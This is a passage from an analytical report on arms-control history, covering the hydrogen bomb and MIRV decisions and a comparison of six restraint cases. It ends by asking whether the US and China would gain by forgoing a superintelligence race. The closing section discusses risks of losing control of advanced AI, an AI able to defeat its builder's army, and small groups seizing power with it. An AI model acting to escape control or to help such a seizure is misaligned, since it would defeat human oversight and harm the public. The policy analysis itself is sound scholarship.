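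Secrecy made it hard for officials to judge the scientists' strongest argument, that atomic bombs were enough. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were. There was no public debate, because Truman wanted to decide before one began. He complained that the military was "blitzing" him into approving the hydrogen bomb, but according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he probably never seriously considered refusing.

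At a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, the three advisers recommended that Truman go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he replied, "we have no choice." In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. The next day Senator Arthur Vandenberg suggested offering to suspend the project if Moscow accepted such controls. When a reporter asked Truman about this on 2 February, he had no comment, according to a transcript at the Truman Library (1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

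Bundy thought that Truman's decision was right on the evidence he had, but that his advisers had given him only two choices, to race for the weapon or to renounce it alone. Nobody told Truman about the alternative Bundy called a thermonuclear test ban, which was implied by Fermi and Rabi's annex. Both countries would have promised not to set off a large thermonuclear explosion, and each could have checked the other from outside. Theoretical research could have continued, so the United States would not have had to start from nothing if the Soviet Union refused or cheated.

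### The last chance for a test ban and the first tests

The idea came up again in early 1952, after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a promising design. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, realised that a ban had to come before the first full test, because afterwards one country would know that its design worked. He took his case to Acheson, who thought the programme could no longer be stopped, and it never reached Truman. The Pentagon wanted to go faster. In his memorandum *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Acting Defense Secretary Foster asked for a new review because recent progress had been so significant.

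On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device in the Pacific that released about ten megatons, or nearly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion. It yielded about 0.4 megatons, mostly from fission, and could not be scaled up in the same way. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb like the American one in November 1955.

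Strauss later claimed that a country that waited would have been at Stalin's mercy. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, compared the tests on both sides and concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet test and still caught up. A rough calculation supports him. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's announcement to their first test. If they had started after the first Soviet test in August 1953 and worked at the same speed, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb. The United States would also have had far more atomic bombs throughout. This assumes that American restraint would not have changed the pace of the Soviet programme. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that no president could have survived the political damage of letting the Soviet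 Union get the hydrogen bomb first.

### Would Stalin have agreed?

Bundy believed that the two countries may have missed a great opportunity, because neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, from building the hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and carried on either way.

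Sakharov worked on the Soviet programme, but he was a young physicist at the time and took no part in Stalin's decisions. His judgement also applies more directly to the majority's proposal that the United States stop alone than to a mutual ban that each side could check. Stalin had rejected the American plan of 1946, but that plan required a powerful international authority, whereas a test ban would not have required any foreigners on Soviet soil.

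Even so, Sakharov is probably right about the outcome. The Soviet Union had very few atomic bombs in 1950, and a ban on larger ones would have preserved the American lead. But his argument is a weaker reason for not proposing talks. A few months of talks would have done the United States little harm if York was right about how much time it had, and a Soviet refusal would have strengthened Truman's case at home and abroad.

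### What was missing for the hydrogen bomb

Several of the five conditions looked better for the hydrogen bomb than for biological weapons. Other countries could detect tests, though not the research that led up to them. A cheater would have needed several years after a first test to build a useful arsenal, and the United States could have caught up in that time. Atomic bombs were a substitute, and the advisory committee wanted more of them.

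Low military value was the condition that failed. The scientists thought a bomb hundreds of times as powerful would add little to a large stock of atomic bombs, but the decision-makers did not believe them. The Joint Chiefs considered any large Soviet advantage unacceptable, whether or not anyone could say what it would be used for. By contrast, most of the government's own experts thought the orbital bomb was worse than the missiles the country already had.

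The shared danger was also hypothetical in 1950. The advisory committee had warned that a few large explosions might spread radioactivity around the world, but nobody had seen it happen. According to committee minutes published by the National Security Archive, a 1954 American test in the Pacific yielded 14 megatons when its designers had expected 2 to 8, and the fallout raised "very serious problems". By then the United States had learned what a test ban would have prevented it from learning, and the Soviet Union learned it the following year.

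### Why several warheads reward striking first

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States first tested one in August 1968. It had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs were a cheap way to put more warheads on the missiles it already had. They would also overwhelm any Soviet missile defence by sending many warheads for each missile launched.

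With MIRVs, an attacker can destroy more missiles in silos than it launches. Suppose each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. A missile with one warhead destroys 0.8 enemy missiles on average, so the attacker uses up its force faster than it destroys the enemy's. A missile with three warheads destroys up to 2.4 on average. In general, a missile with m warheads, each with a chance p of success, destroys up to m × p enemy missiles on average, so a missile with one warhead can never average more than one.

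The table shows an attack under each arrangement. In the second column the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, so a silo survives only if both fail, which happens 4% of the time.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Enemy missiles destroyed | 800 | 960 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | About 1,000 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 200 | 120 |

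An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each disarms itself, but one whose missiles carry three ends up with about eight times as many warheads as its victim. Both sides can work this out, so each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, or to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack, even though the warning may be false.

The example leaves out submarines and bombers. The United States had 656 missiles on submarines, which an attack on silos could not reach, so such a strike would still have been suicidal for the Soviets. The Pentagon worried instead about losing its fastest and most accurate missiles, the ones best able to destroy Soviet silos. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed those American missiles.

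### The campaign to stop the tests

MIRVs were easiest to ban before anyone had finished testing them, because satellites and radars could follow a test flight but could not count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, urged Nixon to propose that both countries stop testing, and some forty senators supported him. One of them, Edmund Muskie, told the Senate that halting the final tests was crucial to a "self-enforcing" ban, according to the Congressional Record. The logic was the same as Fermi and Rabi's, since generals would be reluctant to rely on an untested weapon.

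Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that both sides "stop where we are" on missile launchers, MIRVs and missile defences. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American documents, describes how close Smith came to winning over the officials around Nixon. In June 1969 one of Kissinger's staff warned him that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads, or three for each of the roughly one thousand American Minuteman missiles. If each warhead had the 80% chance of destroying its target used above, about eight Minutemen would survive. Even Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, agreed that June that a ban was in America's interest, though he had changed his mind by September.

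The Joint Chiefs objected that a halt to testing would mean trusting "an unpredictable adversary". Nixon thought the United States could use technology to regain some of the superiority it had lost to the Soviet build-up, and in October he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he wanted "to hold the line". He would not let Smith raise the subject when the talks opened in Helsinki that November. The Soviet delegation did not raise it either, and American tests continued.

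### Two proposals that did not meet

By the spring of 1970 Nixon needed a position for the next round of talks. Ronald Spiers, the State Department official who had recently advised giving up biological weapons, wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970) that a MIRV ban and very low limits on missile defence would serve American security best. Nixon ordered four options, one of which included a MIRV ban, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970).

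The Senate wanted one too. In April it voted 72 to 6 for a resolution, sponsored by Brooke and another Republican, John Cooper, that called for both countries to freeze new strategic weapons. The Congressional Record (1970) shows that Democratic leaders supported the resolution and stressed that the freeze must be mutual and properly verified. The resolution did not bind the president.

Later that month each side proposed a MIRV ban that suited its own position.

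| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The United States had nearly finished testing multiple warheads (MIRVs), and the Soviet Union had not begun. The American proposal would have kept the Soviet Union from learning how to build MIRVs while the United States stockpiled them. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up on testing while the United States kept its MIRVs off its missiles, and nobody would have been able to check whether it did.

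Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to fail, so that they could satisfy the Senate and keep the weapon. Other evidence supports this. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record Nixon saying in 1969 that the United States should raise on-site inspection and "if you give it away get something for it". In *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon quotes Kissinger's remark that the offer would give the administration a "positive public posture". Krepon adds that the Americans wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and have Moscow dismantle some of its early-warning radars.

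Kissinger's office gave a different account in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which argued that the United States had tried to limit the activities that were easiest to verify, and that the Soviet Union had rejected the inspections that a production ban would need. Neither side could have checked production by satellite. But Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought the United States could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspections, because it would see any Soviet tests. The Soviet Union needed inspections more, since the Americans would soon have a tested weapon that they could put on existing missiles. The Soviets still refused them, as they usually did, so the United States was not solely to blame.

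The two proposals could have been combined. The Soviet Union repeated its proposal that November, and a committee of outside advisers to Nixon, chaired by John McCloy, suggested accepting it and adding a ban on flight tests. In its advice, held in the National Security Archive, the committee pointed out that the United States had never offered a flight-test ban without insisting on inspection. By then the United States had finished testing and put its first MIRV missile, Minuteman III, into silos. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a complete ban a year earlier, when Smith wanted to propose one.

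### The Soviet response and Kissinger's regret

The agreements of May 1972 did not limit MIRVs. In June Kissinger told a Senate committee that it would be dangerous for either side to put "a premium on striking first", but in the same briefing he presented the American lead in warheads as an advantage. His deputy put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones.

He expected the lead to last for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too. It did, but Kieninger finds that he and Nixon misjudged how soon Soviet MIRVs would come. When Soviet missiles were close to carrying MIRVs, Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1973) gave Nixon three ways to limit them. Two would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles. Moscow had as little reason to accept this as Nixon had had to stop in 1969.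 It began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Soviet missiles were generally larger and could carry more warheads each, so the technology Nixon had counted on for an advantage eventually gave the Soviet Union the lead in warheads on land-based missiles. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalled the danger that American land-based missiles would be vulnerable by the early 1980s. The two countries did not agree to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles until START II in 1993.

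In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon doubts that ignorance was the problem, because Kissinger explained the threat to American missiles in a memorandum to Nixon in July 1970. The warning about 3,200 warheads had reached him a year earlier. Kissinger's better defence is that the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 new missiles a year and MIRVs were the only counterweight the United States had ready.

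### What was missing for multiple warheads

As that defence shows, restraint failed for lack of a substitute for MIRVs. Kissinger's office wrote in 1972 that the United States had "no ongoing program but MIRV" for its offensive forces. MIRVs would raise the number of Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos. The next submarine and bomber were years away, so giving up MIRVs would have left the administration with nothing to set against the Soviet build-up.

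MIRVs also had much more military value than a missile defence that Congress would not fund. They would work against any target, and they made the rival's defences less useful. The danger to the United States was clear in theory but would begin only when the Soviet Union caught up, and Nixon was betting that this would take a long time.

Visibility and breakout time favored restraint on MIRVs at first, but both later got worse. Until mid-1970, each side could have watched for tests, and a country without a tested design would have needed years to develop one. After that, the United States could quickly add MIRVs to existing missiles, and satellites could not show which missiles had them.

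Restraint on missile defence was therefore connected to the failure to restrain MIRVs. Smith had warned in 1969 that an agreement which left some weapons alone would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The ban he wanted on both missile defence and MIRVs would have closed the main channel that the 1972 agreements left open.

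## What separates the restraints that were reached from those that were not

The table rates the six cases on the five conditions. Each verdict describes how officials in Washington saw the case when they made their decision, because American records are much more complete than Soviet ones. Governments accepted restraint in the first four cases and refused it in the last two.

| Case | Military value | Shared danger | Substitute | Visibility | Breakout time |
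|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low: too slow for the battlefield | Slight: hard to control, but not contagious | Strong: nuclear and chemical weapons | Poor: plants looked civilian | Unfavourable: two to three years to rebuild, with little warning |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | Low: missiles did the job better | Clear: Starfish Prime had damaged both sides' satellites | Complete: missiles on land and at sea | Partial: launches visible, payloads not | Favourable: a useful force needed many launches |
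| Missile defences, 1972 | Low for the time being | Indirect and disputed: the rival's reaction | Strong: offensive missiles | Good: large radars stood in the open | Favourable: years of visible building |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low: another test would prove little | Clear: debris | Strong: jamming, or other test targets | Very good: anyone can track the debris | Days, but a cheater would gain nothing |
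| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | High, despite the scientists' objections | Hypothetical: nobody had seen the fallout | Disputed: a large stock of atomic bombs | Fairly good: tests detectable, research not | Favourable: years from first test to arsenal |
| Multiple warheads, 1969–70 | High: cheap warheads for any target | Real, but delayed until Moscow caught up | None ready for years | Good until testing ended, then poor | Favourable until testing ended, then short |

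### The conditions that match the outcome

Low military value is the only factor present in all four restraints and absent from both failures. The availability of a good substitute nearly fits this pattern. All four restrained weapons had one and multiple warheads did not, but officials disagreed about whether atomic bombs could substitute for the hydrogen bomb.

These two conditions overlap because what a state gains from a weapon depends on what it already has. The scientists who thought atomic bombs were enough also thought the hydrogen bomb would add little. Missile defence is different, because offensive missiles cannot protect a city and were a substitute only in the wider competition.

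Visibility and breakout time do not distinguish the restraints that were reached from those that were not. The United States built the hydrogen bomb even though it could have detected a Soviet one and caught up, and it gave up its anthrax weapons without that assurance. None of the four restraints depended on foreign inspectors. The only proposal that required them was Nixon's offer on multiple warheads, which he probably expected Moscow to refuse.

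Shared danger is only loosely related to which weapons the rivals restrained. It was clearest for the two restraints in space, where people had already seen the damage, though Starfish Prime showed the danger of exploding a bomb in orbit, which is not quite the same as the danger of keeping one there. But missile defences and multiple warheads both threatened their owners indirectly, by giving the rival more reason to strike early. Gerard Smith made that argument to Nixon about both weapons during the same talks, and Nixon limited only missile defences.

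### Unilateral and reciprocal restraint

Being able to see what a rival is doing matters more when a restraint depends on that rival. The United States gave up biological weapons and anti-satellite tests without asking for anything in return, so it did not need to know whether anyone else was doing the same. The agreements on orbital weapons and missile defences were reciprocal, and in both cases American officials expected to notice any violation large enough to matter in time to respond. However, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs or multiple warheads would also have met that standard. Reciprocal agreements therefore seem to need adequate visibility, but visibility alone does not produce them.

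Whether a violation can be hidden also affects how a restraint ends. The Biological Weapons Convention turned an American decision to give up these weapons into a mutual promise, but it gave neither side a better way to check on the other, and the Soviet Union broke it in secret. Nobody could have hidden the nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty banned, and the United States left that treaty openly, with six months' notice.

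The ABM Treaty ended because missile defenses became more valuable, and the same kind of change is now straining the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The anti-satellite pledge, by contrast, is under strain because competition has moved to weapons it does not cover.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on inspection. It studies five international arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, and concludes that verification is essential. START I went further on inspection than any restraint in the table. It let each side keep inspectors at certain factories around the clock to search any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

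Some of the evidence is less favourable to inspectors. An Iranian opposition group, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, much as defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, yet both countries said they would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. A month later, Dmitry Stefanovich judged in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that Russia's offer to respect the limits for another year still held to some extent. Without inspections, though, outsiders can count missiles much more easily than the warheads on them.

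### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that people want arms control for three reasons, depending on what they think causes war. People who blame arms makers, armed forces and the attitudes they encourage want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, which means agreements that restrict those states more than others.

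The purposes also have different timescales. Campaigners for disarmament will accept a small agreement as a step towards a bigger one, while supporters of stability want a permanent fix. Those who seek advantage use an agreement while it helps them and discard it when conditions change. Maurer thinks these differences made the ABM Treaty possible, because each group could expect its benefits at a different time. Some officials held two of these views at once. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a deal could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

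In all four restraints in the table, the defense secretary or his deputy supported the limit, at least at the start, even when the Joint Chiefs objected. In both failures, the defense secretary ended up wanting the weapon. Restraint seems to have needed the consent of people who wanted the United States to stay ahead, and they consented when they thought the country would lose little or gain something. Giving up orbital bombs, for example, helped make American spy satellites acceptable.

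Two rivals can both expect to gain from the same treaty if they value different things. Maurer's example is the 1922 naval treaty, in which Japan accepted a smaller fleet and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger near home. The two proposals on multiple warheads in 1970 offered no such trade because each side asked the other to give up what it most wanted.

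The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, gives a one-sided account, arguing that America's rivals use arms control to gain advantages and that American idealism keeps producing bad deals. The Soviet Union's conduct over biological weapons supports the first claim. But the American record shows that Nixon, Laird and Kissinger also looked for advantages, and they still reached an agreement.

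Maurer's scheme is better at explaining a coalition than predicting one, because almost any agreement can serve one of the three purposes. For example, a ban on hydrogen bombs could have served American advantage by preserving the lead in atomic bombs, but the officials who cared most about that lead wanted the hydrogen bomb anyway.

### Whether the programme had levelled off

Bidgood and Revill compare Nixon's decision on biological weapons with two later unilateral steps. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration was developing new warheads and dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because some officials believed the Soviet Union had just finished a round of testing. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts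 in response about a week later. By then both countries were finishing the modernisation of their arsenals, and the United States had already cancelled new short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells.

From these cases they suggest that unilateral steps may be more workable once development or production of a weapon has levelled off. The two unilateral cases in the table fit this pattern, since the United States had already shown that its germ weapons worked and that its missiles could hit a satellite, and had little more to learn from either. In both failures, the weapon was still in development. The hypothesis does not cover reciprocal agreements, which did not follow the same pattern. The superpowers banned orbital bombs before either had built one, and limited missile defences when both were just starting on them.

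The rival's stage of development matters too, but it does not explain every refusal. The Soviet Union was about to expand its germ weapons programme when Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, and it followed his example only on paper. By 2022, Russia and China had as little need of another anti-satellite test as the United States, yet they refused to match its pledge to stop destructive tests.

Bidgood and Revill also advise governments that want a reply to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. This conflicts with their point about timing. A government finds it easiest to give up a weapon it no longer needs, but the gesture is then least convincing, as Gorbachev discovered in 1985. Nixon destroyed his stocks in public, and even that may not have persuaded the Soviet military.

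### Horror and practicality

In a CNAS study of arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth consider whether states want a limit and whether it can work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to stability. Whether a limit can work depends on how clear it is, whether states can obey it and check that others do, and how many have to agree.

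Only military value does much to distinguish the successes from the failures among the six cases. The attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb failed even though it was the most horrible of the weapons and the scientists who advised against it said so. Each of the Cold War limits, including the two that failed, needed only two countries to work. A ban on testing hydrogen bombs would have been far simpler than the ABM Treaty, with its rules on radars and launchers. CNAS notes that complicated rules can work between two countries in peacetime, which explains part of this pattern. The practical conditions CNAS lists may matter more for limits on how armies use weapons in war. For example, states tried to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities but found the rules too hard to follow once fighting began.

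The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose work CNAS builds on, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states agree to restrain it. Crootof adds that states resist banning a weapon that is the only way to achieve some goal, as multiple warheads were for Nixon.

CNAS nevertheless calls it "oversimplified" to say that states can only ban weapons without military value. Its best evidence is poison gas, which is militarily useful because even the threat of it makes enemy troops fight in masks that restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. Most states have still refrained from using it. CNAS attributes this restraint mainly to the suffering gas causes and the fear that the enemy will reply in kind. It also finds that whether a limit is legally binding makes little difference.

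The two world wars support this, but they also show that a weapon's military value matters. The great powers used gas heavily in the First World War despite an earlier ban on gas shells. In the Second, they held large stocks but hardly used them against each other. They had learned from experience since 1915 that gas would bring retaliation without deciding the war.

### The charge that states give up only what they do not want

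Sceptics can accept most of this and conclude that arms control achieves nothing. In *House of Cards*, the strategist Colin Gray borrows George Will's phrase to argue that agreements are "either impossible or unimportant". He attributes this to what he calls the Arms Control Paradox, in which the more two countries want to fight, the less interest they have in limits that matter. He argues that agreements reflect how well countries are getting along and do not improve relations. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, takes a similar but milder view. It attributes restraint on chemical and biological weapons partly to their being unreliable, hard to control and often ineffective.

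The state of relations between the rivals does not explain these six cases very well. Kennedy's officials proposed the ban on orbital weapons during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States made its anti-satellite pledge less than two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The same negotiation produced limits on missile defences but not on multiple warheads.

The claim about value is stronger, but it assumes anyone could have measured a weapon's value. In practice, people in government often disagreed about it. The Joint Chiefs and the CIA were at odds over orbital bombs, the Senate split evenly on missile defence, and even Laird briefly favoured a ban on multiple warheads.

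A different president, or one more senator voting against Safeguard, might have changed some of these results. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that people have left a surprising number of promising technologies unbuilt, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable.

A sceptic can reply that somebody won each argument, and that the government then acted on the winner's view of what the weapon was worth. This is true, but it becomes circular if the only proof that a state did not want a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. A fair test needs a judgement of the weapon's value from before the decision. Advisers had already rated biological weapons and orbital bombs poorly, which supports the sceptics. So does the anti-satellite pledge, since the United States kept the missile and gave up only a test it no longer needed.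 Missile defence is the exception, because Nixon, Laird and Packard all wanted it but limited it when it became clear that Congress would not fund much of it.

A limit that is easy to accept because a weapon is unattractive can still matter when the weapon becomes attractive. Governments signed the ABM Treaty when missile defences worked badly, and in the 1980s Congress used it as grounds to refuse money for tests that Reagan wanted. How much a limit matters depends on what a government would lose by leaving. The ABM Treaty slowed Reagan's missile defence programme, but George W. Bush withdrew from it. Russia may soon show whether the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit can restrain a government that has found a use for one.

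### What six cases can prove

Six cases cannot prove much about five conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the cases could cover at most six.

A condition could also match the outcomes perfectly by luck. Suppose that none of the five conditions affected the outcome, and that each was favourable in four of the six cases, picked at random. There are 15 ways to choose four cases from six, so any one condition would have a one in 15 chance of matching perfectly. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − (14/15)⁵, or about 29%. The evidence that military value mattered is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the documents show officials arguing about value and acting on their conclusions. But hindsight weakens it, because anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended and may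 infer a weapon's value from the decision to build it.

The cases are not independent either. Nixon made three of the six decisions, with many of the same advisers, and the United States made the choice in every case. Bidgood and Revill give a similar warning about their own three cases. In their annex, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that unilateral steps may never lead to an agreement and are often used to buy time in a tense period. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of them not yet analysed in depth.

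The main pattern would be weaker if a great power had given up a weapon that its leaders valued highly and could not replace. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a possible counterexample, because both superpowers destroyed modern missiles that they had recently deployed. But submarines, bombers and long-range missiles could reach most of the same targets, so it may be another case in which substitutes made the loss acceptable.

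## Would the United States and China gain by forgoing a race in frontier AI?

In the six cases, American officials gave up weapons they thought had little use and built the ones they valued. They clearly value frontier AI. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China on AI, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). But most uses of AI are civilian, unlike those of anthrax or multiple warheads. Some researchers also think that the most advanced form of AI could ruin the country that builds it first.

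### What each country would give up and what it would keep

Hydrogen bombs never brought governments tax revenue, whereas a ban on all frontier AI would take away products that companies already sell and armed forces already use. The Pentagon has made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council as saying that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Neither country is likely to give up these uses, so a realistic limit would have to exempt existing systems and cover only the next, more capable ones.

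Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set the limit at a more advanced level, superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They doubt that arms control for AI in general can succeed, because the same models have both military and civilian uses and will spread through armies and economies. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it. A country could give it up and still try to lead in every other kind of AI.

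The two countries would still give up more than that suggests. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it leads quickly to superintelligence, so a cautious limit would have to stop well short of that point. It would also rule out models that companies want to sell next year. A looser limit would allow more of these models but give less protection.

The military value of the next AI systems is uncertain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list what a country might do if it alone had AI that outperformed people at most cognitive tasks: design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or run very persuasive influence campaigns abroad. Some writers expect a decisive advantage, which would let the country get its way against any rival indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that this is possible, because the country would have to limit the damage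 from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. As the arithmetic of missile defence showed, even a few surviving warheads may do more damage than that.

The hydrogen bomb was in a similar position in 1949, and the Joint Chiefs wanted it anyway. The rivals' relative positions are also similar. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze on the next generation of models would preserve the American lead, as a ban on the hydrogen bomb would have preserved the lead in atomic bombs, so China would want something in return.

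### How a race could endanger the country that wins it

Katzke and Futerman argue against the claim that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That claim assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should fear the race.

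An advantage of this kind would require AI to improve in a sudden leap, because otherwise rivals could keep up, and to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rival government that saw this coming would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small.

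The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Better security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the model and erasing the American lead, but that would give China more reason to attack.

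Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly attacked the leader. This is weak evidence, since the players' decisions put no lives at risk, but it shows that players who think through the situation can choose a preventive attack without being prompted to be reckless.

Even if the race did not lead to war, a country might lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely that is, but they argue that the danger is greater if AI can provide a decisive advantage, for two reasons. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And if AI improved quickly enough to leave all rivals behind, researchers would have little time to work out how to control each new version, while the race would draw people and money away from that work.

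Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders would be dangerous, because the people controlling it could use it to seize power. If the United States won the race, a company, a project leader or a few security officials would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over other countries. Winning might therefore end American democracy, even if the aim was to protect it.

If these dangers are large, each country does better when both hold back than when it races alone, so the situation is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not depend on governments caring about humanity. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk the end of mankind. A government could reject that view and still want to avoid a race that threatened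 its own survival.

### How much trust each side would need

Even if the situation is a trust dilemma, what a government should do depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Katzke and Futerman give two sets of numbers that lead to very different answers.

The payoff table gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/9, which can be true even if the rival will probably race.

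Their other example is an American government on the verge of building superintelligence. It thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control of the system. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Building then carries a 10% risk of disaster and stopping a 20% risk, so the government builds. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence.

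Both examples are trust dilemmas because mutual restraint is the best outcome in each. Winning alone is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint in the table and nine-tenths as much in the second example.

The second example counts only loss of control. Suppose the race also carried a 10% risk of war and a 10% risk that the winners seized power at home, and that the government thought all three outcomes equally bad. The chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That is lower than the 80% chance of avoiding disaster by stopping, so the government would now do better to stop. These figures are invented, but they show that officials can have good reason to stop even if no single danger is overwhelming, provided they believe in several of them.

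### The case for staying ahead

American officials can want to lead in AI without believing that a lead would bring a decisive advantage. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country with the better model can find the weak points in its own networks before an attacker does. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not address this reason for wanting to lead, because it applies only to people who expect the winner to dominate everyone else.

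Their argument also depends on how AI develops. If AI improves gradually and no country can use it to escape nuclear retaliation, a race is less dangerous, and forgoing the next systems would mean giving up growth and better defences for a smaller benefit. Officials who see AI as an unusually important but ordinary technology are therefore consistent in refusing to stop. Still, Bessent's argument justifies staying somewhat ahead, but not going as fast as possible. If China's models also stopped improving, the United States would need a smaller lead to defend itself.

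A more familiar objection is that China would not stop. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its biological weapons programme. Trachtenberg claims that America's adversaries prefer competition to stability, which would strengthen the objection if it is true of China. In the second example, an American official who thinks the race is only moderately dangerous would need to be at least 90% sure that China would also stop.

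Katzke and Futerman treat the United States as a single actor that wants to survive. But the people who decide whether to race might also control the result, and a president or company director may not see his own power as a danger. The loss of democratic checks, which worries American critics, is no reason for the Chinese leadership to hold back, because its power is already concentrated, although it might worry about a company or a faction within the Communist Party gaining control. The two countries' payoffs are therefore unlikely to match.

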